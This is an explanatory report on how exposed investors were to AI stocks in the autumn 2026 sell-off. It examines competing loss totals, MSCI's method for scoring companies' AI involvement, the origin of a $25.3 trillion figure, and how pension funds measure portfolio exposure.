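# How exposed the world's investors were to AI stocks in the November 2026 rout

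## The fall in AI stocks in autumn 2026 and what exposure means

In October and November 2026, shares in the companies that build, house and sell artificial intelligence lost several trillion dollars of market value. AI stocks had gained more than 500% between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and their peak on 6 October 2026, according to the market analyst Jim Bianco in 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI stocks just logged their 7th-worst two-year selloff* (2026). AI companies made up a growing share of the world's stock markets, so a pension fund or a savings plan could hold a lot of their stock without anyone having chosen to bet on AI. When prices fell, fund managers had to work out how much of the money they managed was at stake.

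AI exposure is how much of an investment's value depends on how AI companies perform and how much is spent on AI. It is hard to measure because a company can depend on AI through what it makes, who buys from it or who lends to it.

### From the October peak to early December

Two US indexes help measure the fall. The S&P 500 tracks about 500 large American companies. The Nasdaq Composite tracks nearly every share on the Nasdaq exchange, where most of the big technology companies trade. It reached its record high on 6 October, the same day as AI stocks.

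Selling began within ten days. By 15 October AI shares were falling from Seoul to Wall Street, according to the Israeli report *80 מיליארד דולר נמחקו* (Walla, 2026). On 29 October Cranny (2026) reported in *Manus on Markets* that Big Tech shares had lost another $400 billion. Intel's shares opened more than 25% down the next day, and Bianco ranked the slide in AI stocks as the seventh-largest sell-off of the past two years.

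The US midterm elections of 3 November turned a bad month for AI stocks into a rout. The Democratic Party won a sweeping victory, and voters backed limits on data centres. Technology shares dropped on Wednesday and much further on Thursday 5 November, when an index of chipmakers fell by as much as 11.2% during trading, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). By then, CoreWeave and Nebius, two of the "neoclouds" that rent out AI computing power, had lost at least half their value since 6 October. The S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq entered a correction, a drop of 10% from a recent peak, according to Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026).

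Prices then recovered for a few days. The main indexes finished the following week higher, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops Friday But Ends the Week Up*, and on 13 November the S&P 500 was only about 3% below its record.

The worst week came next, from 16 to 20 November, when the S&P 500 lost 8.6% and the Nasdaq 10%, according to BigGo Finance's *S&P 500 Plunges 8.6% in Worst Week Since 2025* (2026). IANS's *Nasdaq posts worst week since Covid-19 pandemic over AI-linked fears* (2026) reported that it was also the worst week since the Covid slump of March 2020 for the Nasdaq 100, which holds the exchange's largest non-financial companies. That Thursday, Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, went public in the biggest initial public offering in history. Buyers welcomed the offering, but the S&P 500 still fell 2% that day. *Anthropic’s IPO Bust Deepens $4 Trillion AI Wipeout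 on Wall Street* (Lang and Goldfarb, 2026) reported that by Friday afternoon Anthropic had lost most of its opening gain and the Nasdaq Composite had lost all its gains for 2026.

Bargain hunters then returned, and Wall Street had its strongest week in more than a year in the week to 27 November, according to Troise's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026). But the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were still heading for their worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026). The recovery continued into 1 December, as Xinhua reported in *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026), but ended on Friday 4 December. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, fell 7.81% that day, and the S&P 500 ended the week almost unchanged, according to closing figures in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off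 deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

The table gives closing levels for the second half of this period. Its first row comes from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026) and its second from ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026).

| Close | S&P 500 | Distance below October record | Nasdaq Composite | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 November | 7,561.67 | 3% | 25,136.27 | Xinhua |
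| 19 November | 7,175.83 | 8% | 23,879.20 | ABC News |
| 20 November | about 6,910 | 12% | about 22,600 | weekly falls from BigGo Finance, applied to 13 November |
| 27 November | 7,298.34 | 7% | 24,129.50 | Reuters |
| 1 December | 7,404.20 | 5% | 24,800.05 | Xinhua |
| 4 December | 7,297.07 | 7% | 24,186.78 | Xinhua |

At the start of December the broad market was down only slightly. The S&P 500 was still about 6.6% above its level at the start of the year, and the Nasdaq Composite was about 4% above. Some AI shares had fallen much further. Oracle fell again on 4 December and was at its lowest in more than three years.

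### What the loss totals count

The trillion-dollar totals in the headlines are falls in market capitalisation, which is a company's share price multiplied by its number of shares. Nvidia's market capitalisation, for example, fell by nearly $1.4 trillion between its October record and 6 November (Puri, 2026, *Nvidia Has Lost Nearly $1.4 Trillion Since Its October Record*).

The totals differ mainly because each covers different companies over different days. The clearest is from the stock index firm MSCI, which counted only AI stocks, worldwide, between two stated dates. International Business Times' *AI Stocks Lose $6 Trillion. Pension Funds Face Hidden Exposure Risks* (2026) reports its figure. There are at least four competing figures for Thursday 5 November alone. They come from Reuters, which made its estimate during trading, Times of Oman's *AI investment fears wipe out $2.5 trillion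 from US markets* (2026), Patrick's *Greatest loss of wealth in history raises AI doubts* (2026), and the Emirati outlet Al Bayan's *4 تريليونات دولار تتبخر.. هل بدأ تصحيح فقاعة الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* (2026). Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV, gives the largest total of the autumn in *Global stock markets lose nearly $9 trillion as AI selloff rattles investors* (2026).

| Loss | What it counts | Dates | Who gave it |
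|---|---|---|---|
| More than $6 trillion | AI stocks worldwide | 30 September to 6 November | MSCI, in International Business Times |
| More than $2 trillion | Nasdaq 100 companies | 5 November, before the close | Reuters |
| About $2.5 trillion | US stock market | 5 November | Times of Oman |
| $3.6 trillion, probably Australian dollars | Nasdaq | 5 November | Patrick |
| More than $4 trillion | Chip and AI shares | 5 November, possibly a longer period | Al Bayan |
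| More than $4 trillion | Nasdaq Composite companies | 16 to 20 November | Lang and Goldfarb |
| Nearly $9 trillion | All stocks worldwide | Start unclear, to about 20 November | Press TV |

Most of the disagreement over 5 November seems to come from currency. Patrick wrote for an Australian outlet and compared the loss with the value of the whole Australian exchange. His $3.6 trillion equals the Times of Oman's $2.5 trillion if he meant Australian dollars, at about 69 US cents each. The later weekly figure supports the smaller number. If a 10% fall cost the Nasdaq's companies a little over $4 trillion, they were worth a little over $40 trillion beforehand, and the 5.5% drop that Patrick reported for 5 November would have cost them between $2 trillion and $2.5 trillion. Al Bayan's figure is too big for one day on the Nasdaq and may include other markets or earlier days.

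The $9 trillion figure is the least well supported in the table. Press TV named no analyst and gave no starting date for it in its headline and summary, and it covers every kind of company, grocers and airlines as well as chipmakers. It is not absurd, though. If a 4.4% fall in the S&P 500 erased about $2.5 trillion, an 8.6% fall would erase roughly $5 trillion, so US losses in that one week would account for more than half of the total. The other $4 trillion could have come from foreign markets in the same week or from earlier falls since October.

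Adding any of these figures together would be misleading. The Nasdaq includes many companies that have little to do with AI, MSCI's count includes AI companies that trade outside the United States, and stocks partly recovered before 13 November, between MSCI's closing date and the worst week.

The totals also don't measure cash leaving the stock market. A company's market capitalisation is the price of the latest trade multiplied by the total number of shares, including the great majority that nobody sold. If a company has one billion shares at $100 each, it is worth $100 billion. When 10,000 shares then change hands at $90 after bad news, its market value falls by $10 billion to $90 billion, but buyers have paid only $900,000, all of which went to the sellers.

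The loss still matters because shareholders can sell their shares for less and borrow less against them, and a company that issues new shares raises less from each one. How much it hurts shareholders depends on when they bought. On Bianco's figure, $100 in AI stocks at ChatGPT's release had become more than $600 by the October peak, and more than $450 would be left even after a fall of a quarter. Someone who bought on 6 October had no earlier gains to offset the fall. Market value can also recover quickly, as it did when the S&P 500 rose by more than 5% in the week to 27 November. The much larger figure of at least $25.3 trillion, which circulated at the same time, measures investment in companies with direct AI exposure, not losses.

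### The causes that reports gave

In mid-October Walla blamed the fall on rising interest rates, competition from China and the industry's huge debts. In November the focus moved to politics. Investors feared that the Democrats' victory could stall data centre construction, and UBS analysts estimated that pauses could put about 30% of the US capacity due in 2028 at risk, Reuters reported.

Concern about the cost of AI predated the election. *AI bubble fears* (Burton, 2026) describes investment executives discussing the risks of capital expenditure days before the vote. Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on lasting assets, here mostly data centres, chips and power. Borrowing was also a concern, because US interest rates had risen late in the summer and the neoclouds were finding it harder to raise money. Ted Parkhill of Incline Investment Management told Reuters that the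 market was moving "from the promise of AI to the price of AI".

By the third week of November, commentators had offered many explanations for the fall. BigGo Finance cited new US curbs on chip exports and the stock market regulator's scrutiny of Nvidia's accounts. Lang and Goldfarb pointed to the public backlash against data centres, the departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (who returned the following week), and the fading of Anthropic's debut. Alex Witten of the bank Nomura told them "there hasn't been one moment" that explained the fall.

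The fall on 4 December had two immediate triggers. One was a report, described in The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026), that Nvidia would probably delay its quarterly filing. The other was news that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had ended November with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, roughly unchanged in two months and nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter. Doubt about whether AI can earn enough to justify the spending on it lay behind both, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

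### The terms for measuring exposure

Market capitalisation counts every share. The free float counts only the shares that outside investors can buy, which excludes those held by founders, governments and parent companies. If a company is worth $100 billion and its founder keeps 40% of it, the free float is worth $60 billion.

A cap-weighted index weights each company by its market capitalisation, so a few of the largest can move the index in the opposite direction from most of its stocks. On 4 December, the S&P 500 fell about 1.5% even though more of its stocks rose than fell, as Associated Press noted, because those that fell included Nvidia and Broadcom.

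Beta is how far an investment tends to move when a chosen index or basket moves by 1%. A fund with a beta of 1.5 to AI stocks would tend to lose 15% when they lose 10%. A ratio measured over one period may be a poor guide to the next. The Nasdaq Composite fell about 1.2 times as far as the S&P 500 over the week of 16 to 20 November, but 1.6 times as far on 4 December.

Direct exposure means owning shares or debt issued by AI companies, as a teachers' pension fund does if it holds Nvidia shares. Indirect exposure means depending on AI through customers, suppliers, lenders, tax receipts or market sentiment, without owning AI companies' shares or debt. For example, a fund is indirectly exposed if it owns a construction firm whose orders are mostly for data centres. International Business Times observed that this wider exposure is harder to measure, since AI also affects businesses through their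 operating costs and investment plans.

Whether exposure to AI is direct or indirect depends on which companies an analyst counts as AI companies. Constellation Energy, a US power producer, fell 3% on 5 November as investors worried about data centres. Its shareholders have indirect exposure if the definition covers only chips, cloud computing and software, but direct exposure if it also includes the electricity that data centres use. The broader definition also raises the total counted as invested in AI, even though nobody has bought more shares.

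## How MSCI counts AI companies and what the $25.3 trillion includes

Two of the largest AI figures of the autumn, the $6 trillion loss and the $25.3 trillion invested, are based on lists of companies that MSCI drew up. Both figures depend on how much AI business a company needs before MSCI lists it.

MSCI compiles stock indexes that fund managers copy or use as a yardstick. In July 2026 it published rules for scoring how strongly a company is involved in AI, and by the end of August it had launched 14 indexes that use the scores. MSCI wanted to help investors hedge their AI exposure more precisely, according to *MSCI, AI 밸류체인 인덱스 14종 출시...'정밀 헤지'* (황, 2026). Hedging means taking a position that gains when another holding loses.

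### Ten activities in three layers

Some investors count only chipmakers, cloud platforms and data centres as AI, according to a speaker in MSCI's *AI Value Chain* (2026), the transcript of a talk. MSCI also counts companies that supply power to the data centres, prepare data, train models or sell products that depend on AI, and calls the whole set the AI value chain.

In the rules for its AI Value Chain Indexes, MSCI (2026) divides this chain into ten activities and groups them into three layers. A companion document, the *Component Exposure Methodology*, describes what each activity includes and excludes (MSCI, 2026). The table summarizes these descriptions.

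| Layer | Activity | What belongs | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical infrastructure | Hardware for AI | AI processors and memory, chip design tools, chipmaking equipment | General-purpose processors, ordinary memory |
| Physical infrastructure | Energy Providers for AI | Power systems built for AI computing, clean energy under contract to AI data centres | Utilities serving general demand |
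| Physical infrastructure | AI Data Center Infrastructure | Servers, networking, storage and cooling for AI | Cloud platforms, general-purpose data centres |
| Digital infrastructure | AI Cloud Compute | Large cloud platforms and neoclouds that rent out AI computing | Cloud providers with no distinct AI service, resellers |
| Digital infrastructure | AI Data Infrastructure | Collecting, labelling, cleaning and storing data for AI | Ordinary databases and analytics |
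| Digital infrastructure | AI Model Development | Large general-purpose models on commercial release | Models for a single task or field |
| Digital infrastructure | AI Model Training | Tools for training and fine-tuning models | Data labelling, software for end users |
| Digital infrastructure | AI Deployment and Operations | Tools for running, monitoring and safeguarding models | General cybersecurity, consultants |
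| Applications | AI Software Applications | Software with AI at its core | Software in which AI is optional |
| Applications | AI Physical Applications | Robots, vehicles and devices that need AI to work | Component suppliers, machines in which AI is peripheral |

Most of these descriptions are strict. A power company qualifies only if it has equipment, capacity or contracts meant specifically for AI, not just because data centres use electricity. A consultancy that installs other companies' AI software does not qualify.

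### How MSCI measures AI revenue

For each activity, MSCI first narrows the field, starting from the MSCI ACWI IMI, an index of large, medium and small companies in developed and emerging markets. A language model turns a description of the activity into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same for a short description of each company. MSCI then compares each company's list with the activity's, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. It keeps the 300 closest companies and adds the current members of the index. This first pass saves time and computing costs, according to MSCI's *Leveraging Language Models to Capture Investment Strategies*.

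MSCI then examines each company's business segments, the divisions whose revenue the company reports separately (*Strategy Exposure Calculation Methodology*, MSCI 2026). It uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model to compare each segment's description with the activity's description and judge whether the segment mentions the activity. If most of several runs find that it does, the model compares the segment with both columns of the activity's description, which list what belongs and what doesn't. The segment matches if most runs find it closer to what belongs.

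MSCI then divides the revenue of the matched segments by the company's total revenue. The result, which it calls Strategy Exposure, runs from 0% to 100%.

MSCI counts either all of a segment's revenue as AI revenue or none of it, so the result can be far from a company's true AI share. Suppose a company has $100 billion in revenue, including $40 billion from its cloud segment, and $10 billion of that cloud revenue comes from AI. MSCI would put the company's AI share at 40% if the segment matches and at zero if it doesn't. It can't arrive at the true figure of 10%, because the company doesn't report revenue for anything smaller than the segment.

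The first pass probably favours specialists too. A conglomerate that makes lifts, trains and cooling systems for AI data centres may write mostly about lifts and trains when it describes itself. It could then fall outside the 300 closest matches for data centre infrastructure, even if cooling brings in 15% of its revenue.

MSCI recalculates the revenue share every month, but the model reassesses a segment only when its description changes. This keeps the scores stable, though a segment can shift towards AI without a new check if the company still describes it in the same words.

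### How MSCI scores the news

The other part of the score comes from business news about each company. MSCI removes irrelevant stories, labels the rest as positive, neutral or negative for the company, and combines each day's stories into at most one summary per label. Every month it takes the 10% of summaries closest to the activity's description, and GPT-4.1 checks whether they match it. GPT-4.1 checks each summary only once, so a single mistake counts, whereas a mistake about a segment can be outvoted.

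MSCI adds up the company's matching positive and neutral summaries, subtracts the matching negative ones, and divides by the total number of summaries about the company:

News Intensity = (positive matches + neutral matches − negative matches) ÷ all summaries

If a company has 200 summaries, of which 25 positive, 5 neutral and 10 negative ones match the activity, its News Intensity is (25 + 5 − 10) ÷ 200, or 10%. Dividing by all summaries keeps famous companies from scoring highly just because they get a lot of coverage. MSCI also scales the result down for companies with less coverage than the median company in their country. A company with half the median number of summaries has its score halved, so two or three favorable headlines have little effect.

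MSCI then ranks the companies whose News Intensity is above zero. A company at the 60th percentile scores higher than 60% of them. The final score for the activity, which MSCI calls Component Exposure, combines the rank with the revenue share:

Component Exposure = 75% × matched revenue share + 25% × news percentile

A company that earns 20% of its revenue from matched segments and ranks at the 60th news percentile therefore scores 15 + 15 = 30.

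### What a score of 10 lets in

A company enters the AI Value Chain Index if it scores 10 or more on any of the ten activities. MSCI's *Mapping AI Exposure Across Global Markets* (2026), which also uses the scores to rank countries, calls a score of 10 or more "meaningful AI exposure". MSCI does not explain in its rules why it chose 10.

A company with no net positive news needs a revenue share of about 13.3% (10 ÷ 0.75), and one with no matched revenue needs a news percentile of 40 (10 ÷ 0.25). In between, three percentile points of news can replace one percentage point of revenue.

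| News percentile | Revenue share needed to score 10 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 20 | 6.7% |
| 30 | 3.3% |
| 40 or higher | None |

News counts for up to 25 points, a quarter of the formula, so a company can reach the entry score of 10 on news alone.

The news route is also wider than "40th percentile" suggests, because MSCI ranks only companies that already have net positive news about the activity. About 60% of them are at or above the 40th percentile, however little such news they have. If 1,000 companies had net positive news, roughly 600 would qualify even with no AI revenue. If positive AI coverage then spread to 2,000 companies, roughly 1,200 would qualify, even if none had changed what they sell. These figures assume that MSCI gives a revenue share of zero to companies outside the closest 300, which the formula suggests but the rules do not state. If MSCI instead leaves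 those companies unscored, far fewer can qualify through news alone.

MSCI's count can leave out some companies with substantial AI business. A company's overall score is its highest score across the ten activities, not the sum, according to MSCI's *Markets in Focus* (2026). Without news, a company that earns 12% of its revenue from each of AI servers, AI cloud services and AI software, in three separate segments, scores 9 on each activity and is excluded, although AI brings in 36% of its revenue. A company that earns 14% from AI servers and nothing else from AI scores 10.5 and is included.

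Using the highest score also puts very different businesses in the AI Value Chain Index, and their shares can move in opposite directions. In the five weeks to 28 July 2026, MSCI's index of AI hardware companies fell by about 20% and its index of data centre infrastructure by about 15%, while its index of AI software applications rose by about 11%.

### Whether news is a sound proxy for business

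The best reason to use news is that AI contracts can take years to show up in revenue. If a power company signs a contract in 2026 to supply a data centre that opens in 2029, the contract adds nothing to revenue for three years, but the share price can react on the day of the announcement. AI can also be hard to see in company accounts when it is part of a larger business. If an advertising company develops its own large AI models and uses them to sell more advertising, its revenue still comes from advertising, and MSCI's segment check may find no match for model development. News about its models would then be the main evidence that it belongs in the value chain.

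Like MSCI, the rival index firm FTSE Russell uses news. Investment Week's *FTSE Russell launches range of AI-adjusted thematic indices* (2026) reports that the firm had begun to classify companies through AI analysis of news, transcripts and other data.

The weakest part of MSCI's method is that it subtracts negative stories, because a company that makes headlines when its AI orders are collapsing plainly depends on AI. If AI stocks crash, the company with a News Intensity of 10% might again have 200 summaries, but with 60 about AI instead of 40, of which 15 are positive, 10 neutral and 35 negative. Its News Intensity would then be (15 + 10 − 35) ÷ 200, or −5%, and it would drop out of the news ranking even though journalists were writing about its AI business more than before. If 12% of its revenue comes from a matched segment, its score would fall to 9 and it would no longer qualify.

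MSCI reviews index membership at the end of February, May, August and November, using scores from the end of the month before. The November 2026 review therefore used scores from the end of October, and bad news after the midterm elections could not lead MSCI to remove a company until February 2027. MSCI also counts news over a longer "lookback window" to stop companies from moving in and out too often. Its rules for the AI indexes do not give the window's length, so it is hard to work out how much one bad month would matter.

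Publicity causes the opposite problem. Companies can announce AI projects long before they earn anything from them, and some projects never lead to a product. The written descriptions filter out some of this publicity, such as news that a retailer has added a chatbot to its website, because the retailer is not selling AI software. But a story about a planned product can match the description as well as a story about a successful one, and the ranking cannot distinguish between them.

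Whether this matters depends on what the score is for. MSCI describes News Intensity mainly as a measure of attention, and attention can affect prices. If investors read about a company as an AI stock, they may sell it along with other AI stocks, even if AI brings in only 2% of its revenue. News may therefore be better evidence of how a share will trade than of what the company does. It seems reasonable to use news for a quarter of the score when a company already has AI revenue. News is much weaker as the only ground for membership, and requiring every member to have some matched revenue or a signed contract would deal with most of the problem.

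### Which index the $25.3 trillion came from

Reuters published the $25.3 trillion figure on 16 November 2026. According to International Business Times, Reuters counted the money invested in "major global companies" directly exposed to AI, and took the figure from the "MSCI Global Intelligence Index". None of the MSCI indexes described here has that name.

The closest match by name is MSCI's Global Artificial Intelligence Index, which has only one extra word. MSCI chooses its 100 companies using an AI relevance score from MKT MediaStats, a media-data firm, instead of the Component Exposure score. But the index's published value was only $5.02 trillion in November 2025. MSCI gives a newer value on its page for a version of the index that subtracts a fixed 5% a year from performance. The same 100 companies totaled $5.68 trillion at the end of June 2026, less than a quarter of the Reuters figure.

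Several other MSCI indexes cover AI. The narrowest holds 20 AI infrastructure companies. The World AI Effect Select Index holds 50 companies from industries such as chips, software and electricity, and MSCI also publishes a version that limits the size of the largest holdings. The Robotics & AI Index is much broader.

| MSCI index | Companies | Published value | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Artificial Intelligence | 100 | $5.02 trillion | 28 November 2025 |
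| Global Artificial Intelligence, 5% decrement version | 100 | $5.68 trillion | 30 June 2026 |
| Global AI Infrastructure Select 20, 50-point decrement version | 20 | $11.93 trillion | 31 July 2026 |
| World AI Effect Select | 50 | $16.30 trillion | 27 February 2026 |
| World AI Effect Select 10/40 | 50 | $19.76 trillion | 30 June 2026 |
| ACWI IMI Robotics & AI | 577 | $27.55 trillion | 29 August 2025 |

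Twenty companies are worth twice as much as 100, probably because the Global Artificial Intelligence Index caps each company at 10% of the total. Its largest member counted for only $476 billion in November 2025, when Nvidia, Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft were each worth more than $3 trillion. The index either left out all four or counted only part of each one's value, and an index of leading AI companies is unlikely to have left out Nvidia.

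A cap on each company's weight can make an index's total much smaller than the full value of its companies. Suppose an index has 100 companies, five worth $4.5 trillion each and the other 95 worth $2.8 trillion together. Their full value is $25.3 trillion. With a 10% cap, the five giants can make up at most half of the index, so its total is twice $2.8 trillion, or $5.6 trillion, and each giant counts for $560 billion. In this invented example, the full value matches the Reuters figure and the capped total is close to MSCI's published value. The fit is imperfect, since the largest real member counted for only $389 billion in June 2026, but the example shows that a gap this wide is possible. If Reuters used the MSCI index, it probably added up the full value of the companies.

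The other main candidate is the AI Value Chain Index, from which MSCI calculated the $6 trillion loss. *AI抛售超6万亿美元 低AI敞口行业逆势涨5%* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, reported that companies in this index had lost more than $6 trillion by 6 November and that AI-related sectors had fallen by about 14%. If the index fell by the same percentage, its companies were worth about $43 trillion on 30 September ($6 trillion ÷ 0.14) and about $37 trillion on 6 November. A $6 trillion loss would have left them worth $25.3 trillion only if they had fallen by 19%.

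However, the AI Value Chain Index also has a 10% cap. If its members were worth $37 trillion, including four worth $5 trillion each, the other members would be worth $17 trillion and make up 60% of the capped index. The capped total would be about $28 trillion, not far from the Reuters figure. So the $25.3 trillion could be the full value of one index or the capped value of the other.

The closest published value is for the Robotics & AI Index, but it dates from August 2025. AI shares rose steeply afterwards, and MSCI's hardware index gained about 106% in 2026 up to 22 June. By November 2026 the Robotics & AI Index was probably worth well over $27.55 trillion, unless MSCI had removed some of its largest members.

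These values are not enough to identify the matching index. The Global Artificial Intelligence Index seems more likely, because of its name and because "major global companies" describes 100 leading companies better than a list that also includes small ones. A list of the companies Reuters added up, with the value it used for each, would settle the question.

### Whole companies, not AI business

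Whichever index Reuters used, the $25.3 trillion is the market value of shares in the companies on its list, not the amount investors lost in the rout or originally paid. It includes the value of those companies' other businesses, such as search engines, online shops and office software, as well as AI. MSCI's global indexes generally count only a company's free float, so the total may leave out stakes held by founders and governments.

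Three invented companies show the difference. Company A is worth $4 trillion and earns all its revenue from AI chips. Company B is worth $2 trillion and earns 20% of its revenue from AI cloud services. Company C is worth $1 trillion and earns 4% from AI software. A and B are at the 60th news percentile for their activity and C is at the 36th. That gives them scores of 90, 30 and 12, all above the threshold of 10.

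| Company | Market value | MSCI score | Counted by membership | Weighted by score | Weighted by AI revenue share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4 trillion | 90 | $4 trillion | $3.60 trillion | $4.00 trillion |
| B | $2 trillion | 30 | $2 trillion | $0.60 trillion | $0.40 trillion |
| C | $1 trillion | 12 | $1 trillion | $0.12 trillion | $0.04 trillion |
| Total | $7 trillion | | $7 trillion | $4.32 trillion | $4.44 trillion |

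Counting the full value of every member company gives $7 trillion. Multiplying each company's value by its score gives $4.32 trillion, which is 38% less. Company C adds $1 trillion to the first total but only $120 billion to the second.

The membership total also depends heavily on the threshold. If MSCI required a score of 20, Company C would drop out and the total would fall to $6 trillion. At 50, only Company A would remain, and the total would be $4 trillion. The score-weighted total would change much less, from $4.32 trillion to $4.20 trillion at a threshold of 20 and $3.60 trillion at 50, because the companies that drop out contribute little to it.

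Weighting by score is also inexact, because a quarter of the score is a ranking in the news. A chipmaker that sells only AI processors scores 75 if it has no net positive news, so the total would omit a quarter of its value. A company with no AI revenue but a lot of good publicity can score 25, so a quarter of its value would count as AI. The last column of the table avoids this by using revenue alone, but it treats every dollar of revenue as equally valuable. Investors often pay more for a fast-growing AI division than for a mature business with the same sales. If Company B's cloud services bring in 20% of its revenue but account for half of its market value, $1 trillion of that value depends on AI, which is more than either weighted figure.

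The 38% reduction is based on three invented companies, so it doesn't apply to the $25.3 trillion. The real reduction depends on how much of that total comes from companies like A and how much from companies like C.

MSCI uses both approaches. In its indexes for single activities, it weights companies by their scores alone, so a chipmaker worth $5 billion gets the same weight as one worth $4 trillion if both score 90. In the AI Value Chain Index, it weights companies by market capitalisation up to the 10% cap. A large company that scores 12 can have a much bigger weight than a small one that scores 90.

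A looser definition can produce a far larger total. In *The $42 Trillion AI Economy*, Hoffman (2026) counted 218 companies in the S&P 500 as directly exposed to AI in July, worth $42.4 trillion, or 62% of the index. That is $17 trillion more than Reuters' global figure, even though it covers only American companies. Hoffman wrote for BestBrokers, a site that compares stockbrokers, and his count is less reliable than a published index with detailed rules. It includes industrial suppliers, utilities and business software companies that he considers meaningfully connected to AI, and it counts each company at its full value. Falling share prices between July and November may explain part of the gap, but the choice of companies must explain most of it, because even the 8.6% drop in the worst week of the rout would have taken only about $3.6 trillion off his total.

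### Why "at least" is only half right

"At least" $25.3 trillion is the right description if the total is meant to include everything that depends on AI. The figure covers shares in listed companies, so it leaves out the bonds and loans that pay for data centres. It also leaves out companies that were not yet on the stock market, such as Anthropic, which went public three days after Reuters published the figure. MSCI waits until its next quarterly review to add a newly listed company to the AI Value Chain Index.

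Indirect exposure widens the gap. Construction is not among the ten activities, so the $25.3 trillion may leave out firms that build data centres, the banks that lend to them and the towns that tax the finished buildings.

The $25.3 trillion figure could overstate direct exposure to AI. Owning shares in a listed AI company is direct exposure whatever else the company sells, so the figure is a fair count of ownership if the list of companies is sound. But readers may take it to mean that $25.3 trillion depends on the success of AI, and most of the value of a company like B or C may come from its other businesses. If the figure comes from the AI Value Chain Index, it may also include companies that qualified through news and have no AI revenue.

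The sum also moves with share prices, so it was soon out of date. In the week that began on the day Reuters published it, the S&P 500 fell 8.6%. If the companies on the list fell by the same percentage, their value dropped by about $2.2 trillion, to roughly $23.1 trillion. Investors' dependence on AI hardly changed, because a fund that kept the same shares all week still had the same percentage of its portfolio in AI if its other investments fell just as far.

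## How managers measure the AI exposure of a portfolio

Fund managers mainly use three methods to estimate how much a whole portfolio would lose if AI shares fell. They can add up the AI holdings inside every fund they own (look-through), use past returns to calculate how much the portfolio tends to move when AI stocks move (beta), or work out what an assumed shock would do to each asset (a stress test). The three methods can give very different answers for the same portfolio.

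### What managers were doing in autumn 2026

International Business Times reported that managers were reassessing how much of their portfolios depended on AI, including holdings with no obvious connection to it. The worry had spread from technology shares to corporate bonds and businesses that supply data centres. Reuters interviewed investors for its 16 November article, which gave the $25.3 trillion figure. Andy Goldberg, chief investment strategist at Nomura Asset Management, told Reuters that AI investments had become highly interconnected. If he is right, selling one AI stock does little to reduce a portfolio's exposure when the other holdings depend on the same spending.

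Some investors had started looking for AI exposure across their portfolios before the rout. In September, Jared Gross of J.P. Morgan Asset Management said in Institutional Investor's *Investors Need to Go Beyond Traditional Diversification Rules* that AI had "crept into many asset classes that we used to regard as distinct". His firm's *AI-conscious asset allocation* advises investors to estimate the AI risk within each asset class and then the total across all of them. *Allocators overhaul risk models to avoid hidden AI concentration* (Shperlik, 2026), also in September, reported that investors were adopting risk models that cover the whole portfolio, to find hidden links between assets that depend on AI infrastructure.

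By late October, the Ohio School Employees Retirement System, which manages more than $20 billion, had planned a full review of its portfolio to find its AI exposure, according to Sina's *担忧集中度风险，大型养老金计划减持AI投资* (2026). Florida's $233 billion pension fund moved $3.4 billion from stocks to fixed income because it feared that it depended too much on a handful of AI companies, Stanciuc reported on 7 December in *Florida’s pension sells $3.4B of stocks over AI concentration fears* (2026).

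### Look-through

In a look-through, the manager treats each fund as a bundle of the shares and bonds inside it. The AI share of the portfolio is the sum, over all funds, of the fund's weight in the portfolio times the AI share of the fund:

AI share of portfolio = (weight of fund 1 × AI share of fund 1) + (weight of fund 2 × AI share of fund 2) + …

Suppose an investor has 60% of a portfolio in a share fund, and 40% of that fund is in AI companies. The rest of the portfolio has no AI holdings. AI shares then make up 24% of the portfolio (60% × 40%). If they fall by 20% and nothing else moves, the portfolio loses 4.8%.

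The arithmetic is easy, but the manager needs a current list of what every fund owns, which large investors do not always have. Some public pension funds "don't have good regular reporting on where their public equities are", according to Anthony Randazzo, who runs the Equable Institute, a US nonprofit that studies public pensions (Royal, 2026, *Are public pensions embracing AI too much?*).

The manager also has to decide what counts as AI. In 2026, staff at the Los Angeles County Employees Retirement Association realised that their $94 billion fund had become concentrated in AI without anyone intending it. They sorted the companies in all its listed share and private equity holdings into categories such as AI services and AI infrastructure. In July they reported an exposure of between 8% and 19%, according to Randazzo, in *The Many Ways A.I. Will Reshape Pensions*. That is $7.5 billion to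 $17.9 billion. The staff were working from their own fund's holdings, so the range is probably wide more because of how they defined AI than because of missing data.

*AI Exposure Is a Total Portfolio Question*, by Benham and MacLellan, consultants at Meketa Investment Group, gives three definitions of AI exposure. The tight definition covers only companies that design and make computing hardware. The moderate one adds businesses that earn money from AI companies' capital spending, such as power generators, makers of grid equipment and data centre developers. The wide one also includes companies whose competitive position AI may help or harm.

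About 48% of the MSCI USA Index was linked to AI in April 2026 under Meketa's moderate definition. Hoffman's looser count for BestBrokers put 62% of the S&P 500 in AI companies that July. The two indexes hold much the same large American companies. An investor with 60% of a portfolio in a US index fund would have about 29% of the portfolio in AI through that fund by Meketa's count, and 37% by Hoffman's.

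The wide definition includes companies that AI threatens, and Randazzo lists logistics, legal services and media among the industries it may disrupt. Shares in these companies could rise if AI disappoints, partly offsetting losses on chipmakers. A manager who adds the two groups together will therefore overestimate how much the portfolio would lose in an AI sell-off.

Most public pension plans that had reviewed their AI exposure had looked only at listed shares, according to Benham and MacLellan. The pair also estimated it for other kinds of investment, mostly on the moderate definition:

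| Investment | Estimated AI share |
|---|---|
| US shares (MSCI USA) | About 48% |
| Global shares (MSCI ACWI) | About 37% |
| Broad US bond index | 2–4%, debt of the largest cloud companies |
| Mature private equity, mostly buyouts | 10–25% |
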